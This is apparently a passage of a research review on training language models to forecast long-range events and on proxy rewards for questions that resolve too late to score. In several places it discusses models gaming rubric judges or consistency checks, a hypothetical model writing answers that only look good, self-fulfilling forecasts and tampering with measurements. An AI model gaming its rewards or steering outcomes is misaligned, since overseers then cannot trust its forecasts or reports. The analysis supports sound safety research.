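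One comparison in AlphaBet involves the opposite change, from longer horizons in training to shorter ones in testing. Ye and colleagues trained one version with Chandak and colleagues' method, using only articles dated more than 30 days before each question resolved. It did worse than the untrained model on the main test, where the median horizon was 6 days. The shorter horizon may have contributed, but the model's lack of practice at searching was probably the larger problem.

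The closest direct experiment used much simpler models than language models. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict the next state of a physical or mathematical system, then use that prediction to predict the state after it. The paper proved that models trained to predict many steps ahead also do well a few steps ahead, while models trained on only a few steps do worse many steps ahead. It also proved that training gets harder as the horizon grows, because small changes to the weights affect the error more erratically. Numerical experiments supported both results.

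These findings carry over only loosely to language models. The simple models build a long forecast out of many short ones, so small errors accumulate. A language model asked about 2040 usually gives a probability directly, without forecasting every month in between, and it can use what it learned about treaties or wars in pretraining. Its long-range errors may therefore have quite different causes.

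Developers could run a modest version of the missing experiment now. They could train one copy of a model on questions that resolve within 30 days and another on questions that resolve within a year, then test both on new questions that resolve in six months to a year. Because both copies would answer the same test questions, differences in difficulty would not affect the comparison. If the first copy did about as well as the second, short questions would be an adequate substitute for longer ones at roughly ten times the training horizon. Even a clear success would leave horizons beyond a year untested, including ten-year forecasts, which reach more than a hundred times as far ahead as 30-day ones.

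## Arguments for and against transfer to decade-scale questions

Nobody has tested a forecaster on horizons much longer than those it trained on, so the dispute over its ten-year forecasts rests on argument and indirect evidence. Much of the dispute is about which abilities short-resolving questions exercise.

### What short questions teach and what they rarely test

Questions about a ceasefire within three months and questions about 2040 both require a model to find relevant evidence, start from a sensible base rate, give less weight to poor sources and express the remaining uncertainty as a probability. Outcome training can improve at least some of these abilities, as AlphaBet's gains in finding and using articles showed.

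Short questions teach less about structural change, because little of it happens within a few weeks. People who forecast ordinary questions well can miss it too. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. On the 38 questions that have resolved, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The forecasters also misjudged some large changes. Domain experts gave AI systems an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%, but AI systems did so in July 2025. The forecasters expected too much change in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of CO2 from the air in 2024, and the actual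 figure was 0.01 million.

Events without precedent cause a related problem. Suppose such an event has a 1 in 300 chance of happening each month. Rounding this to zero adds only about 0.00001 to a model's expected Brier score on a one-month question, so training barely corrects the error, even though the event has a 55% chance of happening at least once over twenty years.

Long-range outcomes also depend on policies that nobody has chosen yet, whereas short-resolving questions about governments usually concern whether they will carry out an announced plan. For example, whether the US and China join an AI treaty by 2040 depends on leaders who have not taken office and incidents that have not occurred.

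Forecasts can influence those choices. In April 2026 the AI safety organization Redwood Research published Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, which describes a hypothetical case in which several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system predicts that they will speed up. Each company then speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true largely because the companies acted on it. A model trained on past questions gets no practice with forecasts that affect their own outcomes, because its answers can't change outcomes that are already settled.

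### Two models that agree about next month

A model that has learned everything it can from short questions may still be badly wrong about decades. Suppose two models forecast an event that could happen in any month. The constant model gives it a 1% chance every month. The split model gives even odds that the monthly chance is 0 or 2%. Both forecast 1% for next month, so they receive the same score whatever happens, and their forecasts separate only at longer horizons.

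| Horizon | Constant model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 3 months | 2.97% | 2.94% |
| 1 year | 11.4% | 10.8% |
| 5 years | 45% | 35% |
| 10 years | 70% | 46% |
| 20 years | 91% | 50% |

The constant model gives a twenty-year probability of 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%. In the split model, the event never happens if the monthly chance is 0 and is almost certain within twenty years if it is 2%, so the forecast is close to 50%. Both calculations are correct. The constant model implies that a planner should prepare for the event, while the split model makes it valuable to find out first which of the two rates is true.

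Scores on short questions are nearly useless for choosing between the two models. Their three-month forecasts differ by 0.03 percentage points. If every question concerned an independent process, it would take about five million questions for the better model's expected advantage in Brier score to reach twice its standard error. At one year it would take about 45,000. At twenty years, whichever model is wrong has an expected Brier score 0.17 worse than the other's, which is a large difference, but those scores come too late to use in training.

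*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this problem with coin tosses. One forecaster believes a coin lands heads two times in three. Another believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give the next toss a 1/3 chance of tails, but the first gives ten tails in a row a chance of about 1 in 59,000, and the second gives it 1 in 3. Scoring only the next toss can't distinguish them. The paper proves that a forecaster supports good decisions if its joint prediction of all the outcomes the decision depends on is accurate. A twenty-year question in effect depends on the joint outcome of about 240 months, and a one-month question scores only one of them.

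### When repeated questions separate the models

A good reply in principle is that repeated short questions about the same process would make the two models score differently. If the event happens and can happen again, the split model can rule out a rate of zero, so its forecast for the following month rises to 2%, while the constant model stays at 1%. If nothing happens, the split model's monthly forecast falls to 0.88% after one year and 0.46% after five. Wen, Osband and colleagues show that a forecaster that learns step by step has to keep much of its information about joint outcomes to predict well, even when its score depends only on single predictions.

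How much repetition helps depends on the number of outcomes observed for each process. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, consider a large set of coins that may be biased. If someone tosses each coin twice and the four possible results (HH, HT, TH and TT) are equally common, nearly all the coins must be fair. Tossing each coin once would reveal only the average probability of heads. In general, t outcomes per process reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, where p is each process's own probability.

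Suppose a developer follows 1,000 similar processes for a year to test the two models. Both models predict about 120 events in total. About 6 processes will have two or more events if the constant model is right, and about 12 will if half the processes have a zero rate and half have a 2% monthly rate. Observing one randomly chosen month from each process would not distinguish the models, because the event rate would be about 1% in both cases.

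The reply fails in several situations that are common in long-range forecasting:

- **The event can happen only once.** There are then no second events to count. After a year, the event would have happened in about 114 of the 1,000 processes under the constant model and 108 under the split model, a difference well within chance variation.
- **There are no similar processes.** An AI treaty between the US and China has few close relatives, so the evidence may consist of one quiet run. Seventeen quiet months, the length of the longest training window described earlier, favour the split model over the constant one by odds of only 1.01 to 1. Twenty quiet years favour it by 5.6 to 1.
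- **The rate changes.** A third model might expect a 1% monthly chance for three years and 0.1% afterwards. It agrees with the constant model on every question that resolves within three years, but gives the event a 43% chance over twenty years. No number of questions from a 17-month window can separate them.

Current training sets aren't designed to provide repeated evidence about a rate either. Even AlphaBet's several forecasts per event shared a single outcome.

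Developers can at least find out which kind of model they have by asking for the probability that the event happens the month after next, given that it happens next month. The constant model answers 1% and the split model answers 2%. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method. A model learns to predict pairs of independent outcomes produced under the same conditions, and can use the first outcome when predicting the second. The more the first outcome helps, the less the model had learned about the underlying process. The method worked well on ambiguous images, synthetic language data and navigation tasks. World events are harder because each situation has only one outcome. Developers would have to pair similar events, which again requires similar processes.

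The 2022 tournament may be a human parallel to the two models. Forecasters' short-run accuracy there was unrelated to their views of long-run risk, so people with similar records on near-term questions can evidently disagree about 2100. But that finding is based on only 38 questions, and the most and least accurate groups differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, so the tournament could have missed a modest relationship. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new kinds of tournaments, argues that debates about the long term tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

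### The case for a general forecasting skill

Optimists expect training on outcomes to improve judgement in general. Lee and colleagues propose training on a very large scale, with questions from prediction markets, public databases of figures such as GDP, and the web. They expect the resulting ability to reason about probabilities to help general-purpose AI agents and AI systems that do scientific research. Their evidence includes ForecastBench results from summer 2024, in which forecasting accuracy correlated strongly with models' general quality and pretraining compute. Early open models had Brier scores above 0.2, while GPT-4o scored 0.133, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.122 and the superforecasters 0.096.

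These results suggest that forecasting draws heavily on general ability, which should also help with questions about 2040. But the correlation shows that better general models forecast better, while the optimists' proposal depends on forecasting practice improving a model's general judgement. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that models can earn rewards without learning to reason properly more easily in forecasting than in other tasks. Their additional data would widen the range of subjects much more than the range of forecast horizons.

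A common objection to large-scale training is that single outcomes are too noisy to learn from. Optimists reasonably reply that pretraining has the same problem. A language model that predicts the next word well still scores poorly when an unlikely word follows, but the noise averages out over enough text. However, averaging doesn't help distinguish the two models, because training on one-month questions about separate processes leads towards the correct one-month forecast of 1%, which both models already give.

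The best experimental evidence that forecasting training teaches a general skill comes from OpenForecaster. Chandak and colleagues tested the model without news articles on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects). Its calibration improved on all three after forecasting training, so it must have learned more than how often news questions usually resolve yes. They suggest using the improved calibration to reduce false statements, for example by replacing an answer with "I do not know" when the model's confidence is below 10%.

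The result supports transfer across subjects, but a claim about decades needs more evidence. An exam question already has an answer, so the uncertainty is about whether the model knows it. A model may judge this partly by how familiar the subject is, and that familiarity doesn't help it predict an event that depends on future decisions. Calibration on short questions also can't distinguish the constant model from the split model, because about 1% of their one-month forecasts come true either way.

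Chandak and colleagues also checked forecasts with deadlines up to 2028 against ten rules that probabilities should obey. For example, if a model gives a treaty a 30% chance, it should give 70% to there being no treaty. They measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts, and by a statistical test. The main text reports that training improved these measures by 44% and 19%, but the appendix, which lists results for all ten rules, gives 15% and 4%, so the smaller figures seem safer. Violations of the negation rule in the treaty example got worse, by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second.

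Consistency checks like these are useful for long horizons because nobody has to wait for the outcome. If a model gives a treaty a 30% chance and no treaty a 60% chance, at least one forecast is wrong. Passing the checks is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the constant and split models both satisfy every rule and their forecasts still differ by 41 percentage points over twenty years.

### Skewed questions and quiet periods

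Skewed data does not always prevent a skill from transferring. Paleka and colleagues mention ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a disproportionate number of dog breeds. Models trained on it still learn visual features that are useful for other tasks. But Paleka and colleagues find little evidence that good performance on current forecasting benchmarks transfers in the same way.

The skew is largest in the subjects that long-range planners care about. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions tallied earlier, 259 concern science and technology and 98 concern the environment and energy. OpenForecaster's training set is skewed differently, with a person's name as the answer to about 45% of its questions and a location to another 20%. Practice at naming the next chief executive may do little to help a model predict whether an institution will survive.

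Skill doesn't always carry over between question formats either, even when the events are equally near in time. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 20,000 yes/no questions and another on 20,000 open-ended ones, then tested both on open-ended questions from July 2025. On their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, the untrained model scored −0.009. Yes/no training raised this to 0.004, and open-ended training raised it to 0.086. Earlier results showed that training on open-ended questions similarly failed to transfer to yes/no questions. Training on a mixture worked reasonably well for both formats, which suggests that developers should include each kind of question they want a model to answer, but they can't include decade-scale questions.

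The training period can also be unrepresentative. Paleka and colleagues point out that a shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly every important question. If a shock of this size has a 2% chance each year, the chance that it falls within a 17-month training window is about 3%, but the chance of at least one in twenty years is 33%. Most models would therefore train only on outcomes from a period without such a shock, and adding questions from the same months would not fix this.

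There is some evidence that the benefits of training last over time. Chandak and colleagues divided their test questions by month, from May to August 2025. All the models got gradually worse, but the trained versions stayed ahead of the untrained ones throughout. The models always had news up to a month before each question resolved, so this measures how well training holds up as a model's background knowledge ages. The test covers only four months, and the models may have got worse because later questions were harder.

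### Ability and elicitation

A model may make a poor ten-year forecast because it lacks the ability to make a better one, or because it has the ability but an ordinary question doesn't bring it out, which researchers call a failure of elicitation. The two problems would need different remedies.

Arun illustrates the second possibility with an imaginary model called Requiem, which in August 2032 forecasts events a month ahead noticeably better than the best human superforecasters. Its users ask about the presidential election in November. Its answer is polished and thoroughly reasoned, but over the following weeks events diverge from it, even on points where the model's short-range record suggests it should have known better. The users eventually suspect that the training is to blame. Requiem's developers could check its forecasts against real outcomes only when questions resolved within about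 a month. For longer questions, they had another model judge immediately how good the answer looked. Requiem therefore learned to forecast accurately only on short-range questions, and on longer ones it learned to write answers that looked good.

Arun's thought experiment assumes a model that mainly seeks reward it will receive soon, and nobody has shown that current forecasting models are like this. But a weaker version of the scenario doesn't require this motive. Because the question includes the deadline, training on near deadlines can reinforce careful habits that a distant deadline doesn't trigger. A model's answer to a question about 2040 therefore comes largely from earlier training, in which developers often reward answers that people or other models like.

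The experiment proposed earlier would test a model trained on 30-day questions with questions that resolve in six months to a year. If the model did poorly, developers could help tell the two explanations apart by adding a few hundred resolved longer questions to its training. A quick, large improvement on new subjects would suggest that the ability was already there. The improvement would need to appear in AUC-ROC, since the Brier score could improve just because the model had learned how often the longer questions resolve yes.

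Researchers could also probe a trained forecaster's internals, as Sarfati and colleagues did, to test whether it has information about the longer-term questions that its stated forecasts leave out. Their probe found such unstated knowledge in GLM-4.5-Air but not in their outcome-trained forecaster.

An easier test is to compare the reasoning behind a long-range forecast with the model's own short-range forecasts. If its ten-year forecast depends on a law passing this autumn, and the model gives that law a 10% chance when asked directly, it is failing to use its short-range forecasting ability. Telling the model that the long forecast will count towards its reward is a less informative test. If the forecast improved, that would suggest the problem was elicitation, but a lack of improvement would show little, because the model may not act on what it was told. Arun makes a similar point about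 the proposed remedy of chaining short forecasts together, which depends on the model believing that its developers will carry out the scoring.

A weak score on these tests could also mean that nobody can forecast the events well. The experts studied by Tetlock and colleagues barely beat the base rate on border changes 25 years ahead. To rule this out, researchers need a person, market or other model that does better on the same questions with the same information.

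Successful elicitation would not solve the two-model problem. The constant model's best judgement could be 91% and the split model's 50%, and the outcomes of their short training questions would give no reason to prefer either forecast.

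## Training signals for questions that resolve too late

Several proposed rewards replace the outcome of a ten-year question with something available sooner, such as the model's own forecast a month later or another model's assessment of its reasoning. It is hard to ensure that a model which scores well on the replacement also forecasts the distant event well.

### Recursive forecasting

Recursive forecasting, which Arun proposes, splits a long forecast into a chain of short ones. At each date the model forecasts what it will say at the next date. For a presidential election on 7 November, the chain runs as follows:

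1. On 7 August, developers ask the model what it will forecast on 7 September about its own forecast of 7 October.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October. The closer this is to the August answer, the higher the reward for August.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and compare the answer with September's.
4. On 7 November, they score the October forecast against the result.

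Suppose that in August a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and a September debate will move that to 70% or 50% with equal probability. Nothing in August indicates which, so the model's best prediction of its September forecast is 60%. The same reasoning applies to each later forecast, so the model does best in August by giving its honest probability that the candidate will win.

A later forecast is also a less noisy target than the result. The expected advantage of an honest 60% forecast over a 55% forecast would reach twice its standard error after about 1,500 independent elections like this one if both were scored against the results, but after 64 if they were scored against the September forecasts. Needing fewer elections is only useful if the September forecasts are right on average.

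Arun compares the method to temporal-difference learning, an established form of reinforcement learning that adjusts an early estimate towards a later one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) is the September forecast. The immediate reward r is 0 because the question has not resolved yet, and γ, which discounts later rewards, is 1. The learning rate α sets the size of each update. If α is 0.1 and the September forecast is 70%, the August forecast moves from 60% to 61%.

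Temporal-difference learning normally relies on many completed episodes, and a ten-year chain takes a decade to complete. Arun therefore presents the method mainly as a way to get honest long-range answers from a model that already forecasts well but is motivated only by rewards it will receive soon. Developers would explain the chain to the model and hope the incentive works even before any training. Arun reports no experiments.

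### How a small bias adds up

Suppose the true probability is 50% throughout, and the model always adds five points to what it expects its next forecast to be.

| Date | What the model forecasts | Honest answer | Biased answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October | The election result | 50% | 55% |
| 7 September | Its October forecast | 50% | 60% |
| 7 August | Its September forecast | 50% | 65% |

A direct forecast in August would have been off by only five points. A ten-year question with monthly links has 120 links, so a bias of 0.1 points per link would add 12 points.

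The scoring rule affects how fast the bias grows. Arun notes that if a model values high forecasts for their own sake, its bias grows linearly with the length of the chain under the Brier score and exponentially under the log score. For rare events, though, the bias can be much larger under the Brier score over a short chain. A preference strong enough to raise a 50% forecast to 55% would turn a 1% risk into 16% after three links under the Brier score, and into about 1.9% under the log score.

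Some errors enter the chain only once. If the model isn't good enough to forecast the election, its October forecast will be poor, and the earlier links will pass that error back without enlarging it. Arun also argues that training corrects the bias, because each link produces an error that developers can measure. But comparing August's 65% with September's 60% only moves the August forecast towards another wrong one. The election result corrects the October forecast first, and the correction then has to pass back through the earlier links. A developer could try to remove the bias on short chains that finish within months, but this assumes that the correction will carry over to long chains.

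The rewards don't measure accuracy until the chain ends. A model that answers 50% every month gets a perfect reward at every link but the last. The rewards before the last also can't distinguish the constant model, which expects a 1% chance of the event every month, from the split model, which gives even odds that the monthly chance is 0 or 2%. For a ten-year question, the constant model starts at 70.1% and falls to 69.8% after a month without the event, while the split model starts at 45.6% and falls to 45.0%. Under its own assumptions, each model's forecast equals the expected value of its next one.

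### What the chain depends on

The chain needs a real outcome at the end, scored by someone the model expects to be in control. In Arun's extreme case, a model asked to forecast whether AI systems will seize power might give the answer that those systems would later reward. A poor measurement can also distort the forecast. Suppose developers ask which auditing technique will best detect misaligned AI, and measure success on test models that they made misaligned on purpose. The forecaster is then rewarded for naming the technique that works best on the test models, even if that technique would miss real misalignment.

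The model also has to believe that developers will do the scoring. If it suspects a test, it has reason to write whatever looks good immediately. Arun suggests that AI companies build a record of keeping commitments to their models, and thinks that scoring the chain only some of the time might work almost as well as scoring it every time. A company would have to keep this promise through many changes of staff and model over ten years.

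Finally, developers shouldn't train another AI system to obtain favourable forecasts from the chain, because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements that decide the outcome.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published election forecast can affect who votes, and a forecast that AI companies will abandon caution can lead them to do so. Suppose the companies abandon caution with 95% probability if the forecast is above 50%, and with 20% probability otherwise. Forecasts of 95% and 20% are then both correct, because each matches the probability that results from publishing it. The expected Brier score is 0.0475 for the 95% forecast and 0.16 for the 20% forecast, so the reward favours the forecast that makes the companies more likely to abandon caution, and that forecast would pass a calibration test.

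Any outcome reward has this problem, but long-range forecasts give governments and companies more time to react. One remedy Arun mentions is to ask what would happen in a world without the forecast. Nobody can score that answer directly, because that world never occurs. Another is to build models that ignore the effect of their forecasts on other people, which has its own difficulties. The problem gets harder if the same AI also acts between forecasts, since it could help its predictions come true. Using it only for forecasting would reduce this risk but make it less useful.

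### Logical consistency

Consistency checks need no outcome, so they could also serve as a training signal. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* includes a benchmark of 3,000 checks built from 900 generated questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Its main measure is the profit a trader could guarantee from inconsistent forecasts. Under this measure, a ten-point gap matters more near 0% or 100%. If a model gives a 1% chance of a treaty and an 89% chance of no treaty, the guaranteed profit is over five times as large as it is for 50% and 40%. Another, statistical measure expresses the inconsistency in standard deviations.

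The table shows how violations of each rule changed when Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster. Negative numbers are improvements. P, Q and R are events. The last column, from earlier tests of general-purpose models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, gives the correlation between guaranteed profit and the Brier score on questions written from news articles. A high positive number means that models that broke the rule more also forecast less accurately.

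| Rule | Change in guaranteed profit | Change in statistical measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and "not P" add up to 100% | +46% | +37% | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of the same event get the same probability | −33% | −17% | 0.13 |
| If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | −67% | −39% | 0.21 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | −25% | −9% | 0.02 |
| "P and Q" is no more likely than P or Q alone, and no less than their sum minus 100% | −75% | −42% | 0.54 |
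| "P or Q" is at least as likely as either alone, and at most their sum | −12% | +28% | −0.24 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | −31% | −14% | 0.63 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | −15% | −2% | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | −3% | +1% | 0.75 |
| P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q", weighted by the chance of Q | −18% | −19% | −0.11 |

A model that always answers 50% passes seven of these ten rules. The three it fails, the "Q but not P" rule and the two that multiply probabilities, have the highest correlations with the Brier score. OpenForecaster improved most on other rules, and its scores on the two multiplication rules barely changed on the statistical measure. Its better consistency is therefore weak evidence that its forecasts for 2028 are more accurate.

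The correlations are uncertain because the researchers tested only a few models, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the correlation was 0.92 for the two-event multiplication rule and 0.60 for the rule about "not P". On the news questions, the correlation for the "not P" rule was negative.

Chandak and colleagues don't explain why OpenForecaster got worse at making the probabilities of P and "not P" add up to 100%. Training may have taught it to give low probabilities to yes/no questions, since most of them resolve no. It would then give too little probability to both a treaty and no treaty.

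Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The researchers who designed the checks built a system around GPT-4o mini that generated related questions and replaced its forecasts with the consistent set a trader would bet on to profit from the inconsistency. Forecasts of 30% for a treaty and 60% for no treaty would become about 35% and 65%. These add up to 100%, but they would still be badly wrong if the treaty had a 5% chance. The system's forecasts broke the rules it corrected for less often, but they didn't reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. The researchers warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to pass the checks without learning to forecast. They suggest drawing the checks at random or having another agent look for ones the model will fail.

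### Rewards for research and reasoning

A rubric reward scores the work behind a forecast, so a model can receive it the same day. Chai and colleagues trained agents that research a question in segments. At the end of each segment, the agent writes a summary of its current probability, its evidence and what it still needs to find out. It then clears its search results and continues from the summary.

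A judge model, GLM-5.2, scores each segment without knowing the outcome. It grades the agent's searches, its use of evidence, its inferences, its probabilities and the faithfulness of its summary. Each of these five areas has three criteria, each scored from 0 to 2, and the reward is the fraction of the 30 possible points that the segment earns. A segment with a serious violation, such as an invented fact, gets a reward of −1 instead.

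Chai and colleagues first trained Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion weights, to imitate research in segments. They then trained it on the rubric reward with GRPO and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. The table gives Brier scores on questions that had resolved by September 2026.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
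|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, working in segments | – | 0.193 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came from imitation and from working in segments. Rubric training improved the score by another 0.002 with GRPO and 0.015 with PPO. With 126 questions, these gains could be due to chance. The gain from PPO was much larger on ForecastBench. But when Chai and colleagues trained the model without segments and gave one rubric score for the whole answer, PPO left the ForecastBench score almost unchanged at 0.197 and worsened the Polymarket result. GRPO still improved the model in that set-up, to 0.179 on ForecastBench, so the value of the rubric seems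 to depend heavily on the rest of the training.

A model trained with a rubric may learn to impress the judge. After rubric training, the agents' answers were 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO, mostly because of extra reasoning. The reasoning may have improved, or the judge may simply like long explanations. Chai and colleagues prove that their reward pushes the model in the same average direction as outcome rewards, with less noise, provided the rubric is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the outcome reward that such work earns on average. Developers can check calibration on questions that resolve within weeks, but not on ten-year questions, where a polished but wrong answer could earn high scores for years before anyone found out.

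Reasoning errors may also matter less to accuracy than the rubric implies, since they made little difference in the 150 forecasts that Chai and colleagues checked. A good judge could give full marks to both the constant model and the split model, since each has a clear argument and correct arithmetic.

### Models that know nothing after a past date

A model trained only on text from before 1931 can forecast the 1940s, and researchers can score its forecasts today. A modern model can't replace such a model. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove what it knows. Its word associations can also reflect later events. *Time Machine GPT* (2024), which introduced an early series of models with fixed cutoffs, gives the example of a model associating "Enron" with "bankrupt".

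Researchers have since trained larger models of this kind from scratch. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights and a training cutoff at the end of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion weights. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) also lists Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

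Keeping later information out of an old-cutoff model is difficult. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and catalogue notes. Luo and colleagues found that their date filter sometimes used the year a journal began, which let in volumes published decades later. They traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such volumes. Talkie correctly named the person who was US president in 1936. Teaching an old-cutoff model to hold a conversation can add leaks, because developers often use modern models to write the example answers or grade the replies.

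Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on 1,744 historical events. Under the looser of two criteria, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of events after its cutoff. This is only partly reassuring, because the models also knew little about earlier events. Under the stricter criterion, which required the correct year, Talkie knew 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and TypewriterLM at most 6.2%. A model that knows so little about the past is probably a poor guide to how well anyone could have forecast later events.

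There seem to be no proper forecasting tests of these models yet. The nearest thing is a measure of how improbable an event's description is under the model. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes the developers' finding that this improbability rises for events after Talkie's cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Unfamiliar words could cause part of that rise, however predictable the events were. The developers plan to measure how forecasts get worse at longer horizons. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. These anecdotes can't show whether its probabilities are any good.

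The yearly models are more useful for studying today's questions. A model with a 2005 cutoff could make ten-year forecasts that resolved in 2015, using a stored news archive to avoid the search leaks that El Lahib and colleagues found. The questions would also have to come from 2005, to avoid the bias of questions written after the event. But the largest yearly model has only 4 billion weights, according to Luo and colleagues, far fewer than most models that developers have trained to forecast. The 2008 financial crisis would also affect a large share of the answers, since there is only one history to draw them from.

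### Predicting a skilled group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting what another group will forecast. If the other group is skilled and trying to be accurate, the best way to predict its forecast should be to make an accurate one.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary proper scoring or no scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than no scoring. Its answers were slightly less accurate than those under proper scoring, but that difference could be due to chance. People under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under proper scoring. However, they may have regarded the group they were predicting as more skilled than themselves, which would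 have given them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting a group of equals. A second study showed how to run the method but not whether the answers were accurate, because nobody could observe the outcome.

A language model could be trained to match the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, whose forecasts for 2040 are available now. As with Levy's training on market prices, the model gets no credit for being more accurate than the group. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Under a squared-error version of reciprocal scoring, a model that forecast 50% would have had a penalty of 0.23, and one that copied the superforecasters would have had none. Against the real outcome, the two models' Brier scores would have been 0.25 and 0.95.

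Using other language models as the group would be cheaper, but models trained on similar text probably share many errors, and copies of the same model could agree on almost any answer.

### Early indicators

An early indicator is an event that resolves soon and helps predict a later one. For an AI treaty by 2040, it might be whether the US and China open formal negotiations by 2028. For forecasts of AI systems seizing power, Arun suggests "measurable precursors", such as the first failures of the methods developers use to control those systems. These precursors have to come well before a seizure of power, so that developers can still score the forecast and the score still gives the model an incentive to be accurate.

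Training on the indicator teaches only part of the long forecast. Suppose negotiations have a 30% chance of opening by 2028, and a treaty by 2040 has a 60% chance if they open and a 20% chance if they don't. The chance of a treaty is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%. If the 60% were 90% instead, the chance of a treaty would be 41%. Outcomes from 2028 can teach the model the chance that negotiations open, but not how likely they are to lead to a treaty.

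Past cases can help when similar causes recur, as they did for the nuclear specialists Tetlock and colleagues studied. An AI treaty has few close precedents, so its indicators are probably less reliable than those for nuclear weapons. No study appears to have trained a language model on early indicators and then checked its long-range forecasts.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What it needs | What it can verify | Main failure |
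|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive forecasting | Forecasts at many dates, a real outcome at the end and a model that expects the scoring to happen | Whether each forecast predicted the next, and accuracy only at the last link | A bias repeated at each link adds up |
| Logical consistency | Sets of related questions | Whether the forecasts contradict one another | Consistent forecasts can all be wrong |
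| Rubric rewards | A judge and a record of the agent's work | The quality of the research, as the judge sees it | The model learns to look thorough |
| Old-cutoff models | Dated text and questions written without hindsight | Accuracy over decades, on past events | Leaks, weak models and only one history |
| Reciprocal scoring | Forecasts from a skilled group | Agreement with the group | The model learns the group's errors |
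| Early indicators | Events that reliably precede the outcome | Accuracy on the indicator | Nobody can check the link to the outcome in time |

Old-cutoff models are the only one of these options that gives developers decade-scale outcomes now, and developers could also use them to test some of the other signals. A developer could give a model with a 2005 cutoff archived news one month at a time, run a recursive chain to 2015 in a few days, and check whether its 2005 forecasts were better than those of a copy without this training. Consistency training would be just as easy to test. Rubric rewards would be harder to test, because a modern judge has information about what happened by 2015 and might give higher marks to arguments that turned out to be right.
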